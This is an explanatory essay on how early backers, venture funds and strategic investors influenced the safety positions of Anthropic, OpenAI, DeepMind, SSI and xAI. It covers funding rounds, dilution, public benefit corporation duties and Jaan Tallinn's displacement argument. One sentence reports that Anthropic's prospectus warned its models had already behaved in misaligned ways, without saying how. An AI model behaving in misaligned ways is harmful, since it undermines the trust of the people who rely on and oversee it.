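# How investors and early backers shaped the safety positions of AI labs

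## Who pays for frontier AI labs, and what a safety position is

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a secretive lab founded in 2024, hopes to join them. All of them began with outside funding. Some came from wealthy individuals who feared the technology, some from venture capital firms, and much of the largest sums from cloud and chip companies. Most of these labs have also told the public that AI is dangerous and that they take unusual care with it. Critics doubt that the labs will remain as careful once shareholders want a return. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, safety advocates published an open letter against the company and a researcher who had quit in September joined a protest outside its headquarters,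 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

### Why the labs need outside money

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving the model to customers takes more. The lab has to secure most of that capacity before the customers pay. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and took in $4.6 billion of revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.) OpenAI is further from covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

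Anthropic's future spending commitments are much larger than its recent losses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company's operating loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and thezvi points out that at the end of June it still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, so it owes the money even if customer demand falls short.

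### How a funding round works

A private company raises money by selling new shares, and each sale is called a round. Early rounds are usually named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). The company and its new investors first agree on the pre-money valuation, which is what the business is worth before the new money arrives. Adding that money gives the post-money valuation.

Suppose a lab has 100 shares, of which the founders own 80 and an early backer owns 20. A new investor agrees that the lab is worth $80 million and puts in $20 million. At $0.8 million a share, that buys 25 new shares, and the post-money valuation is $100 million. The founders now hold 80 of 125 shares, or 64%, the new investor holds 20%, and the early backer's stake has fallen from 20% to 16%, which is called dilution. Her shares are still worth $16 million, but her voting power has fallen by a fifth. Two more rounds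 on the same terms would leave her with about 10%.

In a larger, real example, OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so investors in the round received about 14% of the company.

Press reports often don't say whether a valuation includes the new investment (post-money) or excludes it (pre-money), and for a young company the difference is large. Published valuations for Anthropic's first round, in 2021, range from about $461 million to about $623 million. The company gave no valuation when it announced the $124 million investment. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* gives the lower figure without saying which kind it is. If it is pre-money, the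 post-money valuation was $585 million, which closes most of the gap. Depending on the figure, the first investors bought between about 20% and 27% of Anthropic.

An investor who bought shares in 2021 and never bought again would have held roughly half of their original percentage by May 2026. This estimate uses Singh's figures for the amounts raised and the valuations in the seven private rounds that followed, and treats every valuation as post-money. Shares issued to staff, and to cloud companies that invested outside those rounds, would have reduced the stake further. An early backer who wants lasting influence therefore has to secure it another way, such as through the company's charter.

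A company can also be set up so that investors' control does not match their ownership. It may issue classes of shares that carry one vote, many votes or none; Anthropic's strategic business partners, for example, hold mainly non-voting shares. The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the investor who leads a funding round often asks for a seat on it. Anthropic has had more than 300 investors, but only one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, sits on its board, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital's playbook*.

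Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors of an ordinary Delaware company answer to the company and its stockholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

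The statute does not fix how much weight each of the three gets. It protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public harmed by an AI system has no standing under this provision. So the PBC form gives directors legal protection to put safety ahead of profit, but it does little to force them to.

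### Three kinds of backer

Risk-motivated investors fund AI labs mainly because they worry about harm from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, led the funding round that Anthropic (2021) announced. The Center for Emerging Risk Research and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, though he is less clearly risk-motivated. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round. The two rounds raised $704 million, about half a percent of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. The investors received a much larger percentage of the company than that because shares were cheap when they invested.

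Venture investors want a return, and they mostly invest money that belongs to others, such as pension funds and university endowments, which they have to give back with a profit. The Straits Times reported that Menlo Ventures raised a separate $750 million vehicle from its own backers just to buy more of Anthropic. Sovereign wealth funds like Singapore's GIC and fund managers like T. Rowe Price are not strictly venture firms, but they buy for the same reason and belong in the same group here.

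Strategic investors are companies that invest partly to gain a customer, a supplier or access to technology. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Business Standard's *Who are the key investors backing AI startup Anthropic ahead of IPO?*. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until Nvidia invested in July 2026 and gave it access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, while Lightspeed, the largest venture investor, owns a little over 2%.

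The table lists the main funding events. The Anthropic rows draw mostly on Singh and Business Standard, and the older rows for the other labs use figures the labs announced or the press reported at the time.

| Lab | Date | Sum | Lead or main investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Jan 2014 | about £400m | Google, buying the whole company | same |
| OpenAI | Dec 2015 | $1bn pledged | Donors including Elon Musk | none (nonprofit) |
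| OpenAI | Jul 2019 | $1bn | Microsoft | undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Jan 2023 | about $10bn | Microsoft | about $29bn |
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | $6.6bn | Thrive Capital | $157bn |
| OpenAI | Mar 2025 | up to $40bn | SoftBank | $300bn |
| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | $122bn | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $852bn |
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | $15bn | Coatue, T. Rowe Price and others | $1.25tn |
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124m | Jaan Tallinn | $461m–$623m |
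| Anthropic | 2022 | $580m | Sam Bankman-Fried | $3bn |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $450m | Spark Capital | $4.5bn |
| Anthropic | 2023–24 | over $750m | Menlo Ventures | about $18bn |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | $3.5bn | Lightspeed | $61.5bn |
| Anthropic | Sep 2025 | $13bn | Iconiq | $183bn |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | $30bn | GIC, Coatue | $380bn |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $965bn |
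| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | $107bn | Stock market listing and private placement | about $1.5tn |
| SSI | Sep 2024 | $1bn | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others | about $5bn |
| SSI | Apr 2025 | about $2bn | Greenoaks | $32bn |
| SSI | Jul 2026 | $5bn (reported) | Nvidia | undisclosed |
| xAI | May 2024 | $6bn | Several venture firms | $24bn |
| xAI | early 2026 | $20bn | Several, including Saudi Arabia's Humain | about $230bn |

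xAI has no later row because it merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion at its own listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What a lab says and what it does

A safety position is what a lab says publicly about the dangers of AI and about how careful it is. Safety practice is what the lab does about those dangers, such as running tests, paying for research, delaying releases and turning down business. People often confuse the two because they can read a lab's position but can't see most of its practice.

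In its 2021 funding announcement, Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company and said the money would go to research. Five years later, it announced a round more than 500 times as large and again put safety research first among the uses of the money, ahead of computing and products (Anthropic, 2026). Its stated position held steady while its lead investors changed from worried individuals to investment funds. But neither announcement gives the share of the money that went to safety work, which we would need to know to judge the company's practice.

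SSI is the extreme case because outsiders can see almost no practice to check its safety position against. It publicly defines itself by a single goal, safe superintelligence, and has disclosed little about its research, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Nvidia may be better able to check it, since it decided to invest after unusual access to SSI's research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*.

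A prospectus is an odd sort of safety position, because lawyers write much of it with lawsuits in mind. Anthropic opened the list of 88 risk factors in its prospectus with a warning that its models had already behaved in misaligned ways. The warning may be candid, but a company that hides a known risk from buyers of its shares can also be liable for their losses. thezvi, reading the same filing, thought that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also noticed that the company would accept outside evaluators inside the lab on its own, but would slow its pace, which would cost it more, only if the rest of the industry did too.

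### Why an investor might accept a safety position

An investor may want safety for its own sake and accept a lower return to get it. Or the investor may see a lab's safety position as a commercial asset that wins over cautious corporate customers, talented staff and officials. Or the investor may prefer that the lab drop the position, but tolerate it because they like the rest of the business. The same person can hold a mixture of these views.

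While a lab is growing fast, an investor with any of the three reasons will buy shares and praise the mission. Praise given around a fundraising is therefore almost no evidence of which reason the investor has.

Better evidence of investors' motives comes from times when safety costs the lab money, such as when it delays a product or refuses a contract. An investor who wants safety for its own sake would probably back the lab even at a loss. One who sees safety as a commercial asset would probably back it for as long as the lab's reputation seemed likely to repay the cost, and one who merely tolerated the position would probably start to press for a change. The terms investors asked for in writing are also useful evidence, because an investor has to give something up in negotiation to get a clause that protects a safety commitment, but can praise the commitment without giving up anything.

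Prices could also show whether a safety position is an asset or a cost, but nobody has isolated its effect. If it is an asset, investors should pay more for a lab that has one than for a similar lab without it, and if it is a cost they should pay less. Anthropic has no close equivalent without the mission to allow that comparison. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the PBC duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and said the prospectus could move that score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, so it at least treated governance as something with a price.

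An investor's other holdings are better evidence of why it invested. Sequoia and Nvidia have each invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI, and Coatue has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. These labs take quite different public positions on safety, so a firm that invests in all of them is probably investing in the industry as a whole. But an investor worried about AI might also want a stake in several labs.

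The timing of Sequoia's investment also makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's safety position persuaded the firm to invest. Sequoia passed on Anthropic at lower valuations and first invested at the start of 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. By then Anthropic had been presenting itself as a safety company for five years, but its revenue and Sequoia's leadership had changed.

### What an investor can do about it

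An investor who dislikes a lab's safety position, or who thinks the lab is not living up to it, has a fairly short list of options:

- Talk to management, in private or in public. This is cheap and binds nobody.
- Vote on matters that go to shareholders, such as mergers and changes to the charter, if the shares carry votes.
- Replace directors. This is normally a shareholder's strongest power, though at Anthropic a trust without a financial stake elects the majority of the board.
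- Sell. In a private company this takes a buyer and often the company's consent, and the buyer may care less about safety than the seller did. Bankman-Fried's shares in Anthropic went to new owners through FTX's bankruptcy.
- Refuse further money.
- Sue, for breach of contract, for misleading statements or, in a PBC, over the balancing duty.

A strategic investor can also exert influence through its supply contracts. Managers can guess what their backers want and act before anyone complains, so the lack of a recorded vote or lawsuit does not show that an investor had no influence.

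Investors can influence a lab by refusing it more money only if the lab needs that money. In autumn 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Its investors were worried about data-centre spending and a falling stock market, not safety, but a lab losing more than $10 billion a quarter has to listen to any concern its investors raise. Anthropic still had most of its cash that year, so it had more freedom to refuse investors' demands, at least until its computing bills come due.

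## Investors who bought in because they feared the technology

In 2021 Anthropic had no product or revenue and needed outside money for almost everything, so its first backers had about as much power to set conditions as any investor in the company ever would. Most of them feared what advanced AI might do, but they asked for very few conditions, at least in writing.

### The first two rounds

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and James McClave also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures), a Swiss grantmaker focused on the risk that future technology will cause suffering on a huge scale. Anthropic named no venture firms among the round's investors.

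Forbes estimates that Tallinn spent about $60 million on Anthropic across its first two rounds, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, so other investors must have supplied at least half of the Series A. Some accounts, including Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, credit him with the whole round.

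Tallinn didn't want the board seat that a lead investor often asks for. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he had seen a seat as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns for limits on AI. He still wanted somebody on the board who shared his worries. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had moved to Moskovitz's grantmaking organisation, Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. Like any director, he owed his duties to the company, and Tallinn could not instruct him.

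Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, which received about 13.5% of Anthropic. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Bankman-Fried was a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with a given sum. Many of its members regard AI as a grave danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said in interviews that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board, so the largest risk-motivated investment in Anthropic came with no formal say in the company.

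### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, seven months after the announcement. A run on deposits had revealed that $8 billion was missing from its customers' accounts, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had used the missing money for luxury property, political donations and investments in startups, including Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*.

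The shares passed to administrators whose job was to repay FTX's creditors, so they cared mainly about price and were not responsible for considering the next owner's views on safety. In March 2024 they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to court documents described in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought $500 million worth, the trading firm Jane Street $100 million, and funds run by Fidelity $50 million. But the administrators had ruled out Saudi buyers, according to a CNBC report cited by The Block. They sold the remaining shares, about 15 million, that May and June for a little over $450 million, according to Минфин's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026).

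The sales brought in about $1.34 billion, well over twice what FTX had paid, and helped fund a plan that offered most customers at least 118% of what FTX owed them in dollars on the day it failed. At Anthropic's first closing price after its listing, the same shares would have been worth about $43.3 billion. (The share counts fit only if each 2024 share has since become about ten.) Bankman-Fried, now serving 25 years, has cited the stake in an appeal to the Supreme Court to help argue that FTX could have repaid everyone.

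Dilution had already cut FTX's stake from about 13.5% to 7.8% by early 2024. HeadTopics estimated that the stake would have been worth $35 billion at a company value of $1.4 trillion, which implies that it would have shrunk to about 2.5% by the time of the listing. That is a much steeper fall than the funding rounds alone would explain.

If people worried about AI were meant to buy the shares to keep them from investors indifferent to its risks, that part of the plan lasted about two years. There is no sign that the trading firm, the fund managers or the Abu Dhabi company bought them to make Anthropic safer.

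### Tallinn's case for investing

Tallinn became interested in AI risk through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. They talked for four hours at an airport restaurant in 2009, and Tallinn left convinced. He began funding small research groups, then invested in AI companies, starting with DeepMind. He offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei there regularly, but never invested in the company. When he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to start a new lab, he got in touch at once.

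Jaan Tallinn has given much the same reasons for investing over the years. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. Funding rounds are limited in size, so a dollar from somebody who worries about AI can keep out a dollar from somebody who doesn't. In a 2024 interview on Manifold, he added that investing gave him a voice inside the company. He also said that he tried not to speed the companies up, and so always stayed a small investor. That is a little hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's first round, even if he supplied less than half of the money.

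He had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might make everyone move faster.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and none of the labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said, and he complained that the labs were worried in private but avoided any public step to address their concerns. He still rated Anthropic as the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude, which it could have released much earlier. But he doubted that anyone should be building such systems, and he now wanted governments to cap the computing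 power used to train a model.

He has since come to expect even less of what an investor can do. In 2024, Manifold's host asked him whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and told Amodei to stop. He answered that he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. Two years later, the host asked whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a highly capable model. "Not directly," he said. He explained that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the board grew, and that events moved so fast that they were hard to follow from outside San Francisco. He didn't think he could make any company do something it didn't want to do. But he welcomed the Mythos decision, which he called the first serious counterexample to his belief that the labs would never restrain themselves.

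Of his two original reasons for investing, displacement is the one he still holds, since he has more or less given up on having a voice, at least as a way to persuade a lab.

### When displacement does good

Displacing other investors helps only if somebody else would have funded the lab. Otherwise, the worried investor has helped to create one more lab. The simple formula below shows this trade-off, with illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

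Let p be the chance that others would have supplied the money anyway. Let v be the value of having a concerned owner in their place. Let c be the net harm from a lab that would not otherwise exist, after subtracting any good it does. The expected effect of investing is then:

p·v − (1 − p)·c

There is a probability p that the lab would exist without the investor, in which case the investor improves it by v. Otherwise, the lab exists only because of the investment, which then does harm c. The expected value of the investment is positive when p is greater than c / (v + c).

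Suppose v is 1 and c is 5, so that creating an extra lab does five times as much harm as a concerned owner does good. Then p must exceed 5/6, or about 0.83. An investor who is 90% sure others would pay expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. One who is 60% sure expects a loss, since 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. If the harm were only as large as the benefit (c = 1), an investor would break even at p = 0.5.

A ratio of five to one is not absurd, because a new frontier lab can change the pace of a whole industry, while a concerned owner with a small stake and no board seat has influence mostly through conversation. But people who disagree about Tallinn's decision can put in their own numbers, and they will usually find that they disagree most about c.

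### Would somebody else have paid in 2021?

Tallinn evidently saw that this mattered. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that before he closed the deal, he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI. This was a sensible test. If a venture firm had offered the full amount on similar terms, p would have been close to 1. But there is no public record of what offers came back, for how much or on what conditions.

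Most of the other evidence suggests that venture firms were not keen to invest. The week Anthropic launched, the newsletter Thoughts in Between remarked that people almost took it for granted that a startup could not compete with DeepMind and OpenAI. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture firms then declined to invest in Anthropic for years because they disliked its unusual structure and thought it cared too much about safety and too little about selling things. Even Tallinn did not expect the company to become profitable, according to people familiar with the investment who spoke to CNBC, whose report NDTV Profit relays. If the lead investor expected no profit, a fund manager who had to answer to pension funds would have struggled to justify the deal.

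However, Anthropic could probably have raised some venture money if it had promised a product sooner, though it might have been a smaller and more ordinary company as a result. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day, and investors were extremely generous to startups in 2021. Cohere, a Canadian company that also trained large language models, raised $40 million from the venture firm Index Ventures and others that September. Inflection, a new lab from a co-founder of DeepMind, raised $225 million in 2022.

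All this makes it hard to put p for the whole Series A as high as 0.83. A roughly even chance seems more plausible, though that is a guess. The formula is also too crude because it treats the outcome as all or nothing, when Anthropic might have raised half as much, or the same amount a year later.

It also matters who the other investors would have been. If Tallinn had stayed out, Moskovitz or Schmidt could have written a larger cheque. That suggests a high p, because the money would have arrived without him, but v would be close to zero, because he would have displaced someone who at least partly shared his worries.

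The Series B looks worse by this standard. As far as the public record shows, nobody else in early 2022 was offering anything close to $500 million to a lab without a product. Money became much easier to raise after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic, and Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023. Without Bankman-Fried's money, Anthropic would perhaps have reached the frontier a year or so later. His investment gave the company an owner who was concerned about the technology, but he had no votes and went bankrupt within months. It is hard to see how the investment helped safety unless Anthropic's existence is good in itself.

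### Whether one more careful lab is a good thing

Anthropic's founders have argued that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, that researchers need access to the most capable models to make them safe, and that a careful lab at the frontier can set standards that others feel pressure to copy. If they are right, adding such a lab reduces the total danger.

The result is then positive for any p, and the advice to investors reverses. With c at −2 and v at 1, an investor who is 90% sure that others would fund the company expects a benefit of 1.1, but one who is only 20% sure expects 1.8. Somebody who believes in Anthropic should therefore look for times when nobody else will fund it, and should want it to grow as fast as possible. Tallinn instead asked Amodei to find other offers first and tried not to speed the company up, which suggests he thought c was probably above zero.

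In the 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn said that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, once hoped to build a large lead, then stop and use it to work on safety. According to Tallinn, this plan stopped working once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. He said staff and ideas moved between the labs, so none could get far ahead, and any lab that slowed down would drop out of the race. The companies he named include Anthropic, in which he had invested. Even without these rivals, the plan might have failed, because DeepMind belonged to Google, which has shareholders too. A single dominant lab also has dangers of its own.

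The best evidence for the founders' view is what Anthropic has done when caution put it at a disadvantage. It held back Claude before ChatGPT came out, and it held back Mythos in 2026. In September 2026 Amodei called in an essay for the industry to slow down, and people listened partly because he ran one of the leading labs. But holding back Claude gained only months, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway and Anthropic followed with its own chatbot in March 2023. These examples suggest Anthropic has sometimes been more careful than its competitors. For c to be negative, though, that extra care has to outweigh the extra speed that comes from having another strong competitor, which is much harder to show.

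### Why an investor who can be replaced gets little

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary industries, where the harm is usually pollution. Their work helps explain why Tallinn ended up with so little influence.

*When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Brest and Born, 2013) distinguishes the good a company does from the good an investor does by funding it. Even an admirable company gains nothing from an investor's money if others would have bought the shares on the same terms. An investor makes a difference by supplying money the company could not otherwise get, or could get only at a higher cost, or by helping in other ways, such as giving advice. Brest and Born had in mind companies that do good, so they treated extra money as a benefit. In Tallinn's case, extra money was something to avoid, which left advice as his way to make a difference.

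In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025), Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp modeled a firm that can choose between clean production and more profitable dirty production. The firm cannot borrow as much as it would like, and investors who care only about profit will fund dirty production. Responsible investors can change the outcome by accepting a lower return and offering the firm enough money to grow larger than it otherwise could, on condition that it produces cleanly. In the model, this works only if the responsible investors care about pollution whether or not they own the polluter. Investors who only want to keep their own portfolios clean stay away, so the firm takes money from profit-seeking investors and pollutes as before.

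Tallinn easily meets that last condition, because he worries about every lab, not just the ones he has invested in. But the rest of the mechanism works only if responsible investors give the firm something it cannot get elsewhere, and Tallinn wanted to supply only money that Anthropic could have raised from others.

The formula misses a problem with displacement because it treats p and v as independent. When p is high, the lab has other offers and can turn away an investor who insists on strict conditions, which lowers v. When p is low, the investor can ask for a great deal but may be bringing a new lab into existence. If an investor who is easy to replace has a v of only 0.2, with c still at 5, the required p rises from 0.83 to 0.96. The investor would then need to be almost certain that others would fund the lab, and in that case would have almost no bargaining power.

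Founders who want careful owners may choose a worried investor over an indifferent one without any bargaining. The benefit is that the company avoids pressure the indifferent investor might have applied. Anthropic spent its first two years on research, with no venture firm as a major owner, and held back Claude during that time. A venture investor on the board in 2022 might have pushed for a quick release. Nobody can prove that, but it is probably the best argument that having worried investors made more than a trivial difference, and it doesn't depend on Jaan Tallinn having changed anyone's mind.

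*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models shareholders who dislike what their company does. Selling usually achieves little, because less scrupulous buyers step in as soon as the price dips. Voting works much better. If most shareholders hold a broad mix of companies and care even slightly about the harm, they will vote for the cleaner option whenever its benefit to society exceeds its cost. But that result needs a majority, and Tallinn owned only about 1% of Anthropic by 2026, while Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes even when he owned 13.5%. The model's account of selling does fit what happened to FTX's shares.

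### The payoff, and the conflict it creates

Forbes estimates that Tallinn's investment company, Metaplanet, owned 1.15% of Anthropic after the private round of May 2026, when the holding was worth about $11.1 billion. At the listing price it was worth $15.6 billion, or 260 times what he had paid. Its value reached $21 billion in the first trades, but by 24 November the shares had fallen below the listing price.

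These are outside estimates, as Tallinn has not said how large his holding is. Rzeczpospolita reports that he declined to comment before the listing. In Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), he said only that several later funding rounds had thoroughly diluted it. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) reports that published estimates of the stake differ by billions of euros.

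The gain on the shares means that displacing an ordinary investor had a benefit largely unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. If an ordinary fund had bought those shares in 2021, the profit would have gone to its clients, but Tallinn may give much of his away. He has already donated between $140 million and $150 million to work on AI safety, biological threats and other dangers to human survival, which is about 1% of the stake's value at the listing price. He told Manifold in 2026 that the whole world spent at most $1 billion a year on AI safety, so the stake could in principle cover that spending for fifteen years. If even half of it goes to useful research, the donations could easily matter more than anything he said to Anthropic as an investor.

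Whether that will happen is still unknown. CzechCrunch reports that he has announced no plans for the money, and Ámbito reports that Anthropic barred certain holders of more than 0.5% from selling for up to a year. Money for safety research can also backfire. Tallinn himself said on Manifold in 2024 that AI developers quickly use almost every safety advance to make their models more capable.

He may now also make some investments to earn money to give away. Ámbito reports that he put $20 million into Situational Awareness, a fund set up by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund trades mainly in listed shares. Buying listed shares doesn't keep other investors out or give the buyer a private hearing with the companies' managers, so neither aim can explain this investment.

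Tallinn also has a conflict of interest. He turned down a board seat in 2021 to avoid one, when his investment was worth tens of millions of dollars. That investment is now most of his fortune. He campaigns for rules that would slow the frontier labs, and if he succeeds, Anthropic's shares might well fall. A 10% drop from the listing price would cost him about $1.6 billion, ten times the total he has given away.

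This does not appear to have softened his public statements. He backed the pause letter in 2023 and a call for a ban on building superintelligence in 2025, and in 2026 he told Manifold that humanity would be about "80% doomed" if he gave up his work on the problem and went dancing. The people he funds may be in a more awkward position. A research group that depends on grants from Anthropic shareholders has a reason to hope the shares do well, and perhaps to hesitate before criticising the company, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet.

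According to press reports from 2025, Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, so that any profit would go to charity and not to him. This removes most of his personal reason to want a higher share price. The groups that depend on his philanthropy still have a reason to want one, because the philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

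## What early money bought at DeepMind and OpenAI

Jaan Tallinn turned down a board seat at Anthropic, but he had taken one at DeepMind about a decade earlier. DeepMind and OpenAI are old enough to show what happens to early backers' influence once a lab needs far more money than they can supply. Their backers tried to influence them through private conversations, board seats, contract terms and finally a lawsuit.

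### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They had no product and no plan to sell one soon. Neuron Makers, an unsigned history site, names Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's Horizons Ventures among the early backers, and describes them as investors who expected the biggest returns from ideas that sounded absurd. By that account, they wanted profit, as venture investors usually do, but were willing to take more risk than most.

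Tallinn and Elon Musk invested in DeepMind because they worried about the technology. According to The News International's *Elon Musk*, Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference that Thiel organised. Thiel had invested in both DeepMind and SpaceX. Musk said in a 2014 television interview he had invested to keep an eye on AI and not for the return.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it bought out all the investors, including the worried ones, and ended whatever formal say they had as shareholders. After that, any protection had to come from the terms of the sale.

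### What Google agreed to

Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it acquired DeepMind, The Christian Science Monitor reported that week in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Hassabis has also said the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The companies have never published the contract, so the public knows about this second term only from Hassabis, who negotiated it.

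The ethics board produced little that outsiders could see. Three years after the sale, the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reported that Google had still not disclosed who sat on the board or whether it met.

DeepMind's safety board seems to have met at least once. In *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby describes a board meeting at SpaceX where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans. They then helped to found OpenAI as a competitor. Hassabis, who had hoped to gather the best AI researchers into one careful team, felt double-crossed, according to the passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. This is mostly his side of the story, because Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book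 Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Musk might reply that he didn't trust Google with the technology, whatever board it set up.

DeepMind's managers evidently found the 2014 terms too weak as well, because they spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* carries its account.

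DeepMind seems to have had little to offer Google in exchange for its freedom. In 2019 it lost about £477 million, and Google forgave it £1.1 billion of debt. It also depended on Google's chips. In a 2017 email published in OpenAI (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 processors for its Go-playing program from Google Brain, Google's other AI lab. He had also heard that DeepMind's researchers ran short of processors when Brain was busy. Sutskever was a competitor making guesses, but nobody disputes that DeepMind depended on Google for computing power.

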